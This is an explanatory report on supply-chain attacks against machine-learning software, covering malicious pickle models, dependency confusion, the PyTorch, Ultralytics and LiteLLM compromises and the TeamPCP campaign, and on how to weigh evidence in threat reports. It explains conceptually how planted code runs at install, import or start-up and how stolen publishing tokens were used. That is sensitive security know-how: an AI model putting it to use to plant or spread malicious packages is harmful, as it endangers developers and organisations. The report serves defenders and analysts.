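# Threat reports on attacks against machine-learning software and model hubs: what they document and how to judge them

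## Machine-learning dependencies and the reports about attacks on them

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker hides harmful code in a component that other people choose to install and build on, and those people then run the code themselves. Machine-learning systems are exposed to this because few teams write much of their own software. They take frameworks, libraries, trained models, datasets and build tools from outside, and each of these is a machine-learning dependency.

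Developers get most of these components from two kinds of public service. Package registries, such as PyPI for Python, distribute software libraries, and model hubs, such as Hugging Face, distribute trained models and datasets. Almost anyone can open an account and upload. PyPI gains about 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). At this volume, nobody reads every upload before it is published. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint government guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also counts infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain. However, planted code travels mainly in packages and model files.

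The public learns of such attacks from reports, which vary a good deal in the evidence their writers could see. To judge a report, a reader needs a rough idea of how a stranger's code comes to run.

### Where a stranger's code runs

A developer who wants to sort customer e-mails by topic can install a library from PyPI with one command, then load a model from Hugging Face with a few lines of Python.

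The installer, pip, fetches the library the developer named (a direct dependency) and whatever that library needs in turn (transitive dependencies), which the developer may never have heard of. Whether any code runs during installation depends on the packaging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) explains that a Python package in source form carries an installation script, which pip executes. A pre-built package has no such script and runs nothing during installation. Pip prefers the pre-built version where one exists and can be set to refuse source packages.

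Next the developer's program imports the library, and Python runs the code at the top level of the library's files. Code inside functions runs only when the program calls them. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) sorted 846 malicious packages by when their code ran: 580 at installation, 161 on import, and 105 only when the program called the poisoned function. Refusing source packages would have blocked most of that sample, but an attacker who knows about the setting can easily move the code to a file that runs on import.

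Malicious code can also sit in a less obvious place, a .pth file included in an installed package. These files normally list folders where Python should look for modules, but any line that starts with the word "import" runs as code every time Python starts, even if the developer's program never uses the package. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, a proposal to change this behaviour, notes that recent supply-chain attacks have used it. According to its release notes, Python 3.15, which came out on 9 October 2026, deprecates such lines in favour of a separate file that names the function to call at start-up. This makes start-up code easier to find and audit, but Warsaw concedes that a malicious package can still name a malicious function.

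Then comes the model.

### Pickle and the safer formats

Loading a trained model can run an attacker's code if the model is stored as a pickle, a Python file format that many models use. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out to rebuild a saved object. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call that function with arguments from the file. A legitimate model needs these instructions to rebuild its weights, the arrays of numbers that make up most of the model, but the format does not restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can therefore name one that runs commands on the computer during loading, before the developer has used the model. *Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, describes how the hub lists the imports in each uploaded pickle and highlights suspicious ones, and warns that the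 check is not foolproof.

*DITTO* (2026) distinguishes code-based formats, such as pickle, from data-based ones, which hold only content that fits a fixed pattern. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, is a data-based format. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file contains a header of at most 100 megabytes describing the arrays, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so an attacker cannot use the mechanism that makes pickle dangerous.

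Developers still need code that specifies how to combine the weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that weight-only formats therefore shift trust to the source of that code. The code often comes from a well-known library, but sometimes it is in Python files in the model's own repository. These files run with the user's full privileges once the user sets the trust_remote_code option, so a repository with safe weights can also contain a harmful script. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%.

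Another defence keeps pickle but restricts what it may do. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, has a "weights-only" loader that permits only a short list of approved functions. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, announced that this loader would become the default from version 2.6. The loader helps, but it doesn't work with every model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) held a model the loader would reject. Some libraries switch the protection off to keep such models working. The loader has also had faults. *PYSEC-2026-2286* (OSV, 2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records one that let a crafted file corrupt memory and possibly run code, until version 2.10.0 fixed it.

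Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Those repositories drew 2.1 billion downloads a month, but about 1.7 billion of these went to repositories that also offered a safetensors version, and the count does not show which file anyone loaded. Repositories with pickle alone accounted for a little over 400 million. By April 2026 Hugging Face was describing safetensors as the hub's default format, so the share of repositories with pickle files may well have fallen since.

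### Routes of attack

An attacker has to get code into one of those places. The easiest way is to upload a package with a look-alike name and wait for somebody to mistype the real one. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) gives the example of "dajngo" for "django".

Dependency confusion can affect users who type a package's name correctly. Many companies keep internal packages on a private server, and an attacker who learns one of the names can publish a package under the same name on PyPI. Willison (2021), in a note on the security researcher Alex Birsan's discovery of the problem, explained that with a common setting, pip checks both places and installs the package with the higher version number. This happened to PyTorch users in late 2022, after someone uploaded a package to PyPI under the name torchtriton, which belonged to a component of PyTorch's nightly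 test releases. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that the uploaded package collected and sent off usernames, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and files from the user's home directory.

An attacker who steals a maintainer's account, or the token a project uses to publish releases, can publish a poisoned version under the project's real name without any naming tricks. An attacker can also tamper with the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes the software, so that clean source code produces a harmful package. Smith and Ingram describe misconfigurations researchers found in the pipeline of TensorFlow, another major framework, that would have allowed malicious releases, but they report no poisoned TensorFlow release.

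On a model hub, an attacker can upload a model whose file or accompanying script runs code when loaded. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker could copy a reputable model, add harmful code, and present the copy as an improved version. Hijacking a respected publisher's account would work even better, because users are more willing to enable trust_remote_code for a name they know.

According to PyPI, most malware on the site arrives in new packages that nobody has reason to install. Malware in an established package can reach many more people, because everyone who installs the latest version gets it. LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' language models through one interface, is installed 15 to 20 million times in a normal week.

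### Who writes the reports

Threat intelligence is collected and analysed information on attackers, their methods and their targets. The people who produce it have very different vantage points.

Maintainers hold their project's accounts, build logs and release history, so they are best placed to work out how an attacker got in, but they cannot see what happened on their users' machines. A registry has records of when a file was uploaded, how often it was downloaded, who complained about it and when it was removed. Users who install the package have the affected computer, so they are often the first to report an attack. For example, FutureSearch, which published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to tell PyPI about malware in LiteLLM.

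Security companies gather samples from many registries and data from their customers' machines, and some scan the hubs directly, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation describes for the company JFrog. They can therefore connect incidents that look separate to each maintainer. But they also sell protection against the danger they describe, and outsiders can rarely inspect the customer data. So it matters whether a report includes indicators, which are technical traces that others can check, such as a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) or a server's address. Cloud providers are in a similar position, but they may also see what a thief does with a stolen key on their service.

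Governments can draw on secret sources and on what victims tell them in confidence, so they often publish conclusions or general guidance with little of the evidence. Academics collect public packages and models in bulk and usually explain their method in enough detail for others to repeat it, but they seldom have access to victims.

Many of these producers describe methods in a shared vocabulary taken from two catalogues by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. ATT&CK covers attack techniques against computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers those against AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), for instance, links its guidance to the ATLAS entry "AI Supply Chain Compromise". A catalogue entry names and describes a technique but doesn't show how often attackers use it.

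### Six levels of claim

According to Ladisa and colleagues, an attack through a package requires that the package be available, that somebody install it, and that its code run. Adding the weakness that comes before these steps, and the victim and damage that come after, gives six levels of claim. The table illustrates all six with an invented shipping firm.

| Level | In the invented case | Evidence that would establish it |
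|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The firm's installer also looks on PyPI for an internal package, "harbour-forecast", and takes the higher version number. | The settings, or a harmless test |
| Malicious artefact | A stranger uploads a "harbour-forecast" to PyPI with code that copies cloud passwords. | The package itself |
| Download | PyPI counts 60 downloads. | The registry's logs |
| Execution | The code runs on two of the firm's servers. Mirror sites and security scanners made the other 58 downloads. | Logs from the two servers |
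| Compromised victim | One server held a working password, and the attacker now has it. | Records of what the server held and sent out |
| Harm | The attacker rents computing power on the firm's account and leaves it a bill of €40,000. | The bill and the account's history |

The evidence becomes less public further down the table. Anyone can inspect the package, but only the firm and its cloud provider can see the bill. A report that stops at the second level may therefore describe a failed attack or a successful one whose victims didn't disclose it, and inspecting the package isn't enough to tell which. A count of 60 downloads also doesn't establish that there were 60 victims, or any at all.

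Even the second level can be doubtful. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* covers two models in which the security company ReversingLabs found code that connected to a fixed internet address. Karlo Zanki, who analysed them for the company, thought they looked "more like a proof-of-concept model" for trying out a new method than like an active attack. Researchers fairly often upload proofs of concept, which show that an attack is possible but do no harm. Code in a model file may also be harmless, as Hugging Face points out in its description of JFrog's scanner. A headline about malicious models on a hub could therefore refer to an active attack, a proof of concept or ordinary code.

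### What "targeting" can mean

Reports often attribute a motive to attackers by stating that they are "targeting" AI. The word can mean that the attackers chose their victims for working with AI, or only that an AI package was within reach.

The LiteLLM compromise shows why the difference is hard to settle. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes the poisoned LiteLLM releases of 24 March 2026 as part of a longer campaign that began five days earlier with Trivy, a security scanner. The campaign then spread to npm, the registry for JavaScript, and to KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx, before it reached LiteLLM and then the software of Telnyx, a telecommunications company. Most of these targets have no particular connection to AI. Akamai (2026), a cloud company, traces the Trivy intrusion to a token that the attacker stole through a misconfigured build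 workflow. PyPI explains that the malware in such a campaign collects publishing tokens from developers' machines, which the attacker uses to compromise more packages. By this account, LiteLLM was compromised because its token was exposed through Trivy.

Still, an attacker with many stolen tokens has to choose which to use, and a library that handles access to paid language models might well look attractive. The malware collected many kinds of credentials and files, so its behaviour doesn't show whether the library was chosen for its connection to AI. Code that searched for model weights or training data would be better evidence of a deliberate choice, as would a list of victims with little in common except AI. In explaining PyTorch's change of default, mikaylagawarecki mentions a case in which AI work was plainly the target, because an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance put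 harmful code into saved models to attack the company's own large training runs.

Nearly everyone who loads a model from a model hub such as Hugging Face works with machine learning, so the victims of a malicious model will be machine-learning users whether or not its author meant to target them.

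## Incident reports from maintainers and package registries

Incident reports that maintainers and registries write from their own records are usually the best available account of how malicious code got in and how long it stayed up, but they are much weaker on whom it hurt. Since 2022, such reports have covered attacks on three projects that machine-learning developers use heavily: PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026.

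### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

PyTorch's maintainers learned of the torchtriton package, the dependency confusion case, on 30 December 2022 and warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build for Linux since 25 December. Stable releases were not affected. News reports put the downloads at more than 2,300. The number of people who ran the harmful program was probably much lower, because it ran only when code imported the triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default.

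The uploader then told the news site BleepingComputer that the package was research into dependency confusion, that they had reported the weakness to Facebook, and that they had deleted the data. This may be true, but the program took SSH keys (which give access to other computers) and up to a thousand files from the home directory, far more than anyone needs to prove that a package was installed. PyTorch could establish what the program collected but not what the uploader meant to do with it, and nobody could verify the deletion.

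Ultralytics makes YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change to its code from a branch whose name contained commands, and a misconfigured GitHub workflow ran them. The attacker used this to poison a cache of files that the release build later used. Ultralytics's own pipeline then published version 8.3.41 with a cryptocurrency miner inside, and that version stayed up for about twelve hours. The next version, 8.3.42, came from the same poisoned pipeline and stayed up for about an hour. Two days later the attacker published two more malicious versions directly, using a PyPI token that Ultralytics had not revoked.

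PyPI could tell the two rounds apart because releases from the project's workflow carried a signed record of where they were built, which the second-round releases lacked. Its analysis did not include a download count for the four versions. The roughly 60 million downloads cited in news reports were the lifetime total for all versions of the package. The public never learned how many machines ran the miner or who collected the proceeds.

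### How LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 has the fullest public record of any attack on a machine-learning package. An attack on the Trivy scanner on 19 March led to it. According to Datadog, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious release of the scanner and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub plug-in to malicious code.

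LiteLLM used Trivy to check its code for flaws. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, list three mistakes that allowed a compromised scanner to lead to a compromised library. The build pipeline did not pin the version of Trivy, so it could install a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps. The credentials for publishing to PyPI were stored in that environment as long-lived tokens. Malicious code in the scanner could therefore copy these tokens, and whoever received them could upload a release from anywhere without changing LiteLLM's source code.

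Dholakia and Jaff call the link to Trivy their "present understanding", and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also presents it as a belief. PyPI states it as the cause without hedging. A registry's logs can identify the token behind an upload but not where an attacker stole it, so PyPI probably learned of the link from the maintainers and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Shared servers and keys tie the attacks on Checkmarx, LiteLLM and Telnyx to one operator, a link that LiteLLM's logs alone could not establish. Datadog found that the LiteLLM malware fetched further instructions from checkmarx.zone, a domain that also appeared in the attack on Checkmarx's tools a day earlier. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, malware in Telnyx's package encrypted stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware.

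The domain's name has caused some confusion because it imitates a real security company, Checkmarx. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* blames the compromise on "a malicious Checkmarx security scanner" and credits this finding to Snyk, another security company. But Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to a different scanner, Trivy. FutureSearch is an excellent source on what happened to its own machine, but here it misreported Snyk's finding.

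### Two malicious versions, thirteen minutes apart

The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both contained the same payload. It collected passwords, cloud keys, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM did not own. It then installed a program that checked the attacker's server for new instructions every 50 minutes. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together, it tried to install itself on every server in the cluster.

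The versions differed in when the payload ran. In 1.82.7, the attacker put the payload in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only if a program imported that component. A developer who used LiteLLM only to call models from their own code could have installed 1.82.7 without running the malware. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which ran the payload whenever Python started.

FutureSearch says that every pip installation of 1.82.8 executed the payload, because pip is itself a Python program. This is slightly overstated. The Python process running pip had started before the malicious .pth file was installed, so the payload would normally have run only when the next Python process started. On a developer's laptop or a build server that usually happens soon, so the practical difference is small, but installing the package is still not the same as running the payload.

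### An accidental discovery

A bug in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery. Willison (2026) identifies the discoverer as Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with timestamps.

At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the upload of version 1.82.8, a code editor on McMahon's laptop started a plug-in that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest version. The .pth file launched a second Python process to steal data. Each new process read the same .pth file as it started and launched another, until about 11,000 processes had frozen the machine. McMahon forced a restart at 11:09, which stopped the malware from installing its permanent component. That component remained on the disk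 as an empty file created at 11:07.

Claude Code first wrongly attributed the processes to one of its own sessions running out of control, and then to an editor update. McMahon kept investigating, and at 11:40 a search of the installed files found the malicious one. LiteLLM's releases on GitHub did not include version 1.82.8, which suggested that somebody had uploaded it straight to PyPI. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI inside an isolated container to confirm that the file came from the registry and not from the laptop. FutureSearch e-mailed PyPI and LiteLLM and published a warning at 12:02.

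McMahon's own project accepted only LiteLLM versions below 1.77.3, so it was never at risk. The bad version was installed through the plug-in. If the malware's author had tested the launcher properly, the laptop would have kept working and McMahon would have had no reason to investigate.

PyPI received 13 user reports in all. In *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*, published the same day, the security company Sonatype says its automated system detected and blocked both versions within seconds. Outsiders can't check this, and the article ends with a description of the products that do the blocking. If the claim is right, Sonatype's customers may have been protected from the start. Other users had to wait for a frozen laptop to reveal the problem, and PyPI's timeline puts the first report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

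### Forty minutes or three hours?

Published figures for how long the bad versions were available differ more than fourfold, even when they come from people with good access to the facts.

| Source | Position | Reported time online | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Maintainer | About 40 minutes | Quarantine by PyPI |
| FutureSearch | Affected user | 46 minutes | Quarantine, at 11:25 UTC |
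| Sonatype | Security company | At least two hours | Not stated |
| PyPI | Registry | 2 hours 32 minutes | Quarantine |
| Snyk | Security company | About three hours | Quarantine, at about 13:38 UTC |

FutureSearch's own evidence contradicts a quarantine time of 11:25. Its engineer downloaded the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58 and reported it only after that.

PyPI's figures fit that evidence very well. PyPI published intervals rather than clock times, but if the first interval starts with the upload of 1.82.7 at 10:39, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes later, at 11:58, the same minute FutureSearch gives for its e-mail to PyPI. Adding the remaining interval puts the quarantine at about 13:11. PyPI carried out and logged the quarantine, so its figure of roughly two and a half hours is the one to use. Snyk's time is about half an hour later, and Sonatype's "at least two hours" is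 consistent with both.

The source of the shorter figure is unclear. LiteLLM and FutureSearch may have relied on the same mistaken time, or one may have copied the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is correct.

Some of the longer figures measure something else. In its notice, LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package up to 16:00 UTC to check their systems, a window of more than five hours. LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the files by then, according to Dholakia and Jaff, and a generous window is sensible in a warning. PyPI's report also gives a time of 3 hours 42 minutes, but that is for the Telnyx package.

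Quarantine also doesn't protect people who already have the file. Installers cache their downloads and may reuse them later, so FutureSearch told users to empty those caches. McMahon triggered the malware a second time that day just by reopening the editor.

### A government advisory a day later

The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Supply Chain Compromise of LiteLLM via TeamPCP Campaign* (2026) came out on 25 March. Its only reference is a blog post by the security company JFrog. The advisory describes no victim in the Emirates, no network traffic and no sample that the Council obtained itself, although its opening statement that the Council "has observed" the attack suggests that the government is reporting from its own monitoring.

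The advisory is useful to a defender because it lists file hashes, domains and clean-up steps in one place. As evidence about the attack, it adds nothing that a reader could separate from JFrog's post, so it should not be counted as independent confirmation. It is also firmer than some earlier reports about who was responsible. On 24 March Sonatype wrote only of indications that the activity might be associated with a group called TeamPCP, and said attribution was under investigation. A day later the Council attributed the attack to TeamPCP without that caution, giving no new grounds.

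### Three numbers for the size of the attack

Coverage of the March attack mixed different kinds of numbers. Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens*, a repost of a BleepingComputer story, reports that LiteLLM had 3.4 million downloads a day and more than 95 million in the preceding month. These figures measure LiteLLM's popularity, and nearly all of those downloads were of clean versions. The story also reports the attackers' claim to have stolen data from hundreds of thousands of devices.

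The third number is 46,996, the total downloads of the two malicious versions in the 46 minutes before the supposed quarantine (14,532 of version 1.82.7 and 32,464 of version 1.82.8). Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, credits the count to Daniel Hnyk, who took it from PyPI's public download logs.

Is Hnyk's count plausible? At 3.4 million downloads a day, 46 minutes would normally bring

3,400,000 × 46 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 109,000 downloads.

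The count is 43% of that. A shortfall is expected, because many projects pin LiteLLM to a specific version and so kept downloading older, clean releases. The 43% is consistent with PyPI's estimate that between 40 and 50% of LiteLLM installations take the newest version.

The match is partly luck, though. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic lower, at around 1,700 downloads a minute, which would make Hnyk's count 60% of expected traffic. Traffic also varies with the hour and the day, so a check like this can confirm little more than a number's order of magnitude.

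More importantly, the count of 46,996 stops at 11:25, when the malicious versions were still available. PyPI's count for the whole attack is over 119,000. The two counts are compatible. If Hnyk's is right for the first 46 minutes, about 72,000 downloads followed in the remaining 106 minutes, and the rate fell from around 1,020 a minute to 680. Public warnings from 12:02 onwards may explain some of the slowdown. PyPI's figure is the better measure of how many times it served the malware.

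The attackers' claim of hundreds of thousands is larger still, and exceeds what the 119,000 downloads would account for even if each had gone to a different machine and run there. The claim could still be true, because one download can end up on many machines and the group may also have counted its victims from Trivy and npm. But nobody outside the group has substantiated it, and hackers who depend on their reputation have reason to exaggerate.

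### From downloads to victims

A download in PyPI's logs means that the registry sent a file to someone who requested it. It doesn't establish that anyone was harmed, and download counts can overstate or understate the number of victims.

Some downloaders never run the files they fetch. Mirrors, which keep complete copies of the registry, download new files automatically, and security companies download them to scan. The logs record which tool made each request, which helps a little, but a scanner that uses pip looks the same in them as a developer who does. Of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8, pip made 23,142 and uv, a faster alternative to pip, made 8,901. The other 421 came from everything else, including any mirror software that identifies itself.

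Automated builds inflate the count much more. A company that rebuilds and tests its software 300 times a day, each time on a fresh temporary machine that reinstalls every library, would have downloaded the malware about 32 times before the quarantine. Those downloads would represent one victim, or none if the machines held no passwords worth stealing. FutureSearch describes the 23,142 pip downloads as that many "environments" where the malware ran, which may be nearly right if each temporary machine counts as an environment. But in the same article's headline, FutureSearch asks whether the reader was "one of the 47,000", which treats downloads as people.

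Download counts can also understate the number of victims. Many companies run an internal mirror that downloads a package once and then serves it to hundreds of employees. A developer who built a container image (a packaged copy of a program and its libraries) during the attack could have run it on any number of servers after a single download.

FutureSearch also found that 2,054 of the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version. This is a share of packages, whereas PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% take the newest release is a share of installations. An abandoned hobby project therefore counts as much as a popular framework in the 88%. The figure also leaves out lock files, which application developers can use to fix the exact version of every library, whatever those libraries would accept. On the other hand, FutureSearch looked only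 at direct dependencies, so it missed packages that rely on LiteLLM through another package.

### Who has confirmed being a victim

For all the downloads, very few organisations have come forward. FutureSearch did, and described its own damage as minimal.

The most prominent victim is Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to help train AI models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. A week after the attack, Mercor confirmed a security incident connected with LiteLLM. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for security professionals, called this the first official disclosure by a victim of the campaign.

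Fortune (2026) and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* both reported Mercor's description of itself as one of thousands of companies affected. Because both outlets were repeating the same statement, their agreement doesn't make it more reliable. Mercor had first-hand knowledge of its own breach but no obvious way to count other victims, and a company that has just been breached would rather be one of thousands than one of a few.

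It is harder to establish what Mercor lost. The extortion group LAPSUS$ claimed to hold about 4 terabytes of the company's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the intruders reportedly got in with a stolen credential for the company's private network. LiteLLM malware could well have stolen such a credential. But TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say whether the LAPSUS$ claim was connected to the incident, or whether anyone had taken customer data. Mercor has confirmed that it was a victim, but the account of what it lost still rests on LAPSUS$'s claim.

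Australian police later gave figures for the whole TeamPCP campaign when they charged two men as alleged participants. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* (2026) reports a police estimate of more than 1,000 organisations potentially compromised, over 500,000 credentials stolen and at least 300 gigabytes of data taken. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others. Mercor referred to "thousands" of organisations affected through LiteLLM alone, and LAPSUS$ claims to have more than ten times as much data from one company. The police figures are minimums, however, and may not include the Mercor data.

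Police can seize computers and maintainers cannot, so the police estimate deserves some weight. It may not be wholly independent, because the investigation started in April with information from several unnamed security companies, according to ThePrint (2026). The same article quotes a Google analyst who ranks TeamPCP among the most impactful attackers of 2026.

### October 2026: a malicious release with a valid signature

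LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated the steps of its pipeline, began signing its container images, and adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces stored tokens with short-lived ones issued to a particular build workflow. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the March attack. That seems right, since there would have been no long-lived PyPI token to steal. But it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the build workflow, because they could publish without a long-lived token.

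*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers, describes what happened next.

On 27 May 2026 somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The file was in a public repository. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. GitHub did not ask the attacker for a second factor, because it issues such tokens after the user has passed two-factor authentication.

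The attacker used the owner's access to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows sent out whatever secrets they could reach, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then proposed a change, disguised as an ordinary one, that would have made LiteLLM's release repository fetch its code from a malicious copy. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

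The remaining safeguard was that a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

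The result was version 1.107.0, which LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" on 21 October. In March, McMahon had realized something was wrong because the release was missing from GitHub. That kind of check works only if the attacker bypasses the normal release process. A valid signature shows that a file came from the project's pipeline, as the October release did.

LiteLLM's account gives the times to within a few minutes. The release went up at about 11:40 UTC, the team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, about an hour and three-quarters after the release. Dealing with the official container images, which had not been affected in March, took until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary for Korean PyTorch users, adds that the malicious images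 also went out under general labels such as "latest", so anyone who started a fresh copy under that label in those hours received the malware.

Outsiders supplied the evidence of what happened to users. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. That is about 470 a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March by PyPI's figures. The rate may have been lower because more projects had started to pin their versions or because fewer people were installing LiteLLM.

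Wiz also found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. This is much stronger evidence of compromise than a download count, because the malware must have run on somebody's machine and sent back credentials. Wiz linked the behaviour to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts at their expense. By 26 October, however, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

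There is more evidence of motive in the October incident than in the March one. The March malware took every kind of credential it could find, whereas the October intruder, according to Jensen and Wang, searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI providers' services. The tests of Amazon accounts are consistent with that interest. The attacker seems to have wanted access to paid AI models and to have chosen LiteLLM because it handles that access. Jensen and Wang could observe the search because it took place on their own systems, but they do not name the attacker.

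### How far to trust a maintainer's account

The admissions in these reports are the easiest part to believe. A company that sells an AI gateway gains nothing by revealing that it forgot to cancel a master key for almost five months, or that it loosened its release rules in the week of an attack. The same is true of the three mistakes that Dholakia and Jaff listed in March. Outsiders can check much of the rest by comparing upload times with PyPI's records or, if they have a copy of the bad release, by examining its code. First-hand reports are therefore strong evidence for the attack route, the affected versions and, except for March's 40 minutes, the timing.

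Early versions of incident reports need more care. When PyTorchKR wrote its summary, LiteLLM thought the attacker had found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was reachable from the internet, but it had not confirmed the original point of entry. Jensen and Wang's account, published later the same day, replaced this explanation with one involving the forgotten key and the agent system. LiteLLM left the earlier text online with a note that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete. That is good practice, but it does not correct copies people had already made of the first explanation.

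The tone changed along with the reported facts. In its first post, LiteLLM stressed that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's analysis makes this hard to accept, because one forgotten key led to a token that could override nearly everything else.

Omissions in incident reports are harder to spot than mistakes. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attacker in March used a compromised GitHub account to close the public discussion of the malware, deface 15 repositories and expose 70 private ones. An hour after its warning, FutureSearch reported that the owner's account had closed the discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with comments. Neither LiteLLM's *Security Update* nor Dholakia and Jaff's summary mentions any of this. Both assure readers that no malicious code entered the main branch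 of the source code, which can be true even if private repositories were exposed.

LiteLLM also has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers. In its notices, it emphasises that the March attack did not affect its hosted service and that the October attack did not affect its private enterprise release. These statements may well be right, and they matter to the customers concerned, but only LiteLLM can check them. It did not rely solely on its own review in March, when it brought in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and the security firm Veria Labs, although it chose both. Soon after the October attack, LiteLLM announced a private registry where organisations could get the most urgent security fixes before the public did.

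PyPI has less at stake in the reputation of any single project, but it has its own reputation for removing malware quickly. The 40-minute figure would have helped that reputation as much as LiteLLM's. PyPI published two and a half hours instead, which is another reason to prefer its number.

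## Malicious models and packages found by security researchers

When someone poisons LiteLLM, its maintainers have both the motive and the records to investigate. But a malicious model on a hub often has no maintainer except the attacker, so the first public account usually comes from a security researcher who came across the file. Researchers can take the file apart and run it on an isolated test machine, so they are reliable on what the code does. But they rarely see the computers of the people who downloaded it, so most of their reports establish only that the artefact is malicious and give a download count. Among the main finds from 2024 to 2026, only one, published by the company Pluto Security in October 2026, included good evidence that the code had run on other people's machines.

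### Two early finds

In February 2024, JFrog flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that about a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the user's computer. About half were in a vaguer category of models that could hijack objects on the user's device. One model, goober2, tried to open a reverse shell to a remote address.

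JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of these models. The 100 files it counted may therefore include experiments as well as attacks, in unknown proportions, and the count does not measure the number of victims.

People sometimes mistake harmless experiments for attacks. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a complaint thread on Hugging Face, one user reported a 44-byte file as suspicious. The uploader replied that it was a proof of concept for a missing check in software that reads model files, and that the repository's description explained this. The user wrote "My mistake" and admitted they had not verified anything first.

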